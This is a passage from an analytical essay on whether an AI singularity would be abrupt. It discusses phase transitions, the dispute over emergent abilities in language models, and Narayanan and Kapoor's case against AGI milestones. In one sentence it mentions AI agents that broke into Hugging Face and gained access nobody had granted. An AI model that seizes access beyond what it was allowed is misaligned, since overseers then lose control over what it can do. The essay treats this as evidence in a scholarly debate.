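Boiling water, the usual example of a sharp threshold, changes state abruptly when plotted against temperature but gradually when plotted against time. Turning a litre of boiling water into steam takes nearly seven times as much energy as heating it from 20°C to 100°C, so a stove that brings the water to the boil in five minutes needs more than half an hour to boil it all away.

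Even the temperature is exact only in theory. Physicists define a phase transition as a point where a quantity called the free energy stops being smooth. They calculate the free energy from a sum over every arrangement the molecules could take:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT),

where E is the energy of an arrangement, T is the temperature and k is a constant. Each term changes smoothly with temperature, and adding up a finite number of smooth terms always gives a smooth total. A true break can appear only in the limit of infinitely many molecules.

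A toy model shows how little this matters for a kettle. Suppose N water molecules are always either all liquid or all vapour. Near the boiling point T₀, which is 373 degrees above absolute zero, the chance of finding them as vapour is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−13N(T − T₀)/T₀)),

where 13 reflects the energy needed to free one molecule from the liquid. The chance rises from 10% to 90% over about 126/N degrees. With 100 molecules, the transition is spread over more than a degree. With a million, it takes about a ten-thousandth of a degree, and a cup of water contains so many molecules that no thermometer could detect the spread.

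Societies are more like the small cluster of molecules. The world has about 200 governments and a handful of leading AI companies, which, unlike water molecules, differ from one another. Even if delegation to machines worked like boiling, different firms and countries would probably cross the threshold at different times, and the world's total delegation would rise gradually. The change would still be important, just as a hundred molecules that boil over a range of more than a degree still end up as vapour.

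### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have also argued about whether sharp changes are real or come from the way people measure them. The argument started with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper compared this pattern to a phase transition.

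Wei and colleagues gave arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers as one example. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and then their scores jumped. On a test covering 57 school and professional subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues didn't regard these sizes as fixed, since better training data might produce the same ability in a smaller model.

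*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparent sudden jumps in ability to the way answers are scored. Suppose a model earns a point only if all five digits of its answer are right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and errors in different digits are independent, its chance of earning the point is p⁵.

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
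|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

As language models grow, the number of wrong digits in their arithmetic answers falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays low and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, the jumps disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. The researchers also produced an apparent jump in an image model by choosing a strict score.

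Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that scoring whole answers could hide gradual progress, and found such progress on six tasks where the usual scores were flat. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, since jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scores are all-or-nothing too, because a model gets no credit for nearly preferring the right option.

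Later work supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) related abilities to a model's average error in predicting text during training. Some abilities improved sharply only once this error fell below a certain level, even when measured on continuous scores.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, with models of the same size differing only in their random starting values. At some sizes, the models formed two groups, one that had learned to add numbers longer than any in training and one that had not. As the models got bigger, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score. They found a similar split when they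 partly reset a language model 80 times and retrained it to answer multiple-choice questions. An ability can therefore appear suddenly in a single model while the chance of its appearing rises smoothly.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside models, using copies saved at many stages of training from ten runs of each model size. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different time in each run, and on average earlier in larger models. It coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model decides which earlier words to use. Copying the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump largely gave it the ability too. This is good evidence of a real internal change, though "abruptly" here means between two saved copies, usually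 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. The best-documented jumps are in narrow skills, and several come from models far smaller than commercial ones, so they don't establish that general intelligence will arrive in a jump. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) makes a related distinction between emergent capabilities and emergent intelligence.

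The dispute is relevant to the singularity in two ways. First, an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. If an AI agent has to complete 100 steps without a mistake, improving its reliability on each step from 97% to 99.9% raises its chance of finishing from about 5% to 90%. Its employer would experience that as a sudden change, even though the improvement per step was smooth.

Second, Zhao and colleagues could average over hundreds of runs, but history happens only once. Even if the probability of runaway AI research rose smoothly from year to year, people would see it either happen or not, so a smooth forecast is compatible with an abrupt event.

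*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent jump still appears under a different measure and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it. People who claim to have seen a technological threshold can use the same checks. Stripe's surge in new companies does poorly on the first, since it was much smaller in national data.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against milestones

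In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of capability will mark a sudden change in AI's effects. They published it after OpenAI released o3, a model that some commentators were describing as a kind of AGI. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be unmistakable or its effects to be immediate. The atomic bomb had both properties, which made it a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project.

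Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that technologies spread slowly, which is the lag Kokotajlo described. Electricity and computing took decades to change the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which belongs to an AI system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. They don't think people would have to lose control at any level of capability.

They add that nobody will be able to recognise AGI when it arrives, only later, once its effects are visible. A system can pass tests without being useful, and researchers can't easily observe whether it understands the world as people do. If AGI is defined as doing most jobs better than people, whether a system qualifies also depends on the world around it. For example, whether AI can replace medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients.

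The distinction between capability and power is useful but less secure than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, like Marcus, that better barriers would have stopped the attack. That is probably true, but if barriers have to improve as systems become more capable, control depends partly on capability.

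Defenders of a threshold can also question how slow the spread must be. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI systems will have to learn to handle unusual cases by working inside real organisations, which takes time. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asks what would happen if systems became better at transferring skills from areas with plentiful training data. They would then need less practice in each new workplace, though firms would still need time to decide whether to trust them.

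The best reply is that a company that builds AI can use it immediately in its own research, without having to win customers or wait for other industries to reorganise. A self-sustaining research loop could therefore start inside one company while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as computing costs and the collection of real-world data to limit such a loop. But they accept that they could be wrong, that the loop could cause "some discontinuities in impact", and that the world needs ways to detect it early. They still object that definitions of AGI don't capture such a loop, since a system could count as AGI while being far from improving itself.

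That concedes at least the possibility of the threshold that Good and most specialists care about. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does establish that businesses and governments would learn very little from an announcement of AGI. It also makes a sudden change across the whole economy unlikely. But it doesn't rule out a gradual change in kind. Their own example of lasting transformation is the Industrial Revolution, when growth averaged under 3% a year.

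### Should people stop using the word?

If "singularity" is both vague and ambiguous, people might do better to drop it and discuss the five tests separately. Vagueness alone would be a poor reason, since "adult" and "recession" are vague too. Ambiguity is more serious, because two people arguing about whether the singularity has begun may disagree only about what the word means. Eden points out that it covers both the arrival of superintelligent machines, usually seen as a danger, and the enhancement of people through technology, usually seen as a hope. *Making AI Inevitable* cites a count of nine overlapping theories.

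Blake Elias proposes giving up the distinction. He argues that people have never fully controlled technology, because society shapes individuals more than they shape it, and that no single event separates a past under human control from a future outside it. He expects several continuous, perhaps rapid, changes. He considers it more precise to ask when technology will begin to maintain and reproduce itself. It can't do so at present, since data centres would rust and factories would stop if everyone disappeared.

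Asking how long machines would last without people reverses the usual measure of dependence. This test is clearer than "beyond human control", but it also has borderline cases. A solar-powered weather station might run for years without help, though it could never build another.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar case against the term "AGI". She recommends that anyone who expects a phase change name the milestone that would trigger it, such as fully automated AI research, and explain why. Her advice would have improved every declaration of 2026, though Clark came closest to following it.

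However, dropping the word "singularity" doesn't remove the ideas behind it. Fisher and Severini describe how some writers stopped using the term because Kurzweil's version sounded religious, but may have kept its assumptions about where technology is heading. Those assumptions are easier to examine when the word identifies them.

The separate tests would also leave out the boldest part of the original theory, Good and Vinge's argument that passing one test leads to passing others. Someone could check all five tests every year without asking whether passing one made the next more likely. "Singularity" is worth keeping as a name for that combined claim but is much less useful as a label for a date.

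For the separate tests, people can choose a boundary. Meteorologists call a tropical storm a hurricane once its sustained winds reach 74 miles an hour. Nothing special happens to the air at that speed, but the cutoff lets forecasters compare storms and issue consistent warnings. Nordhaus's 20% growth rate could serve the same purpose if economists agree on it before growth gets close to it.
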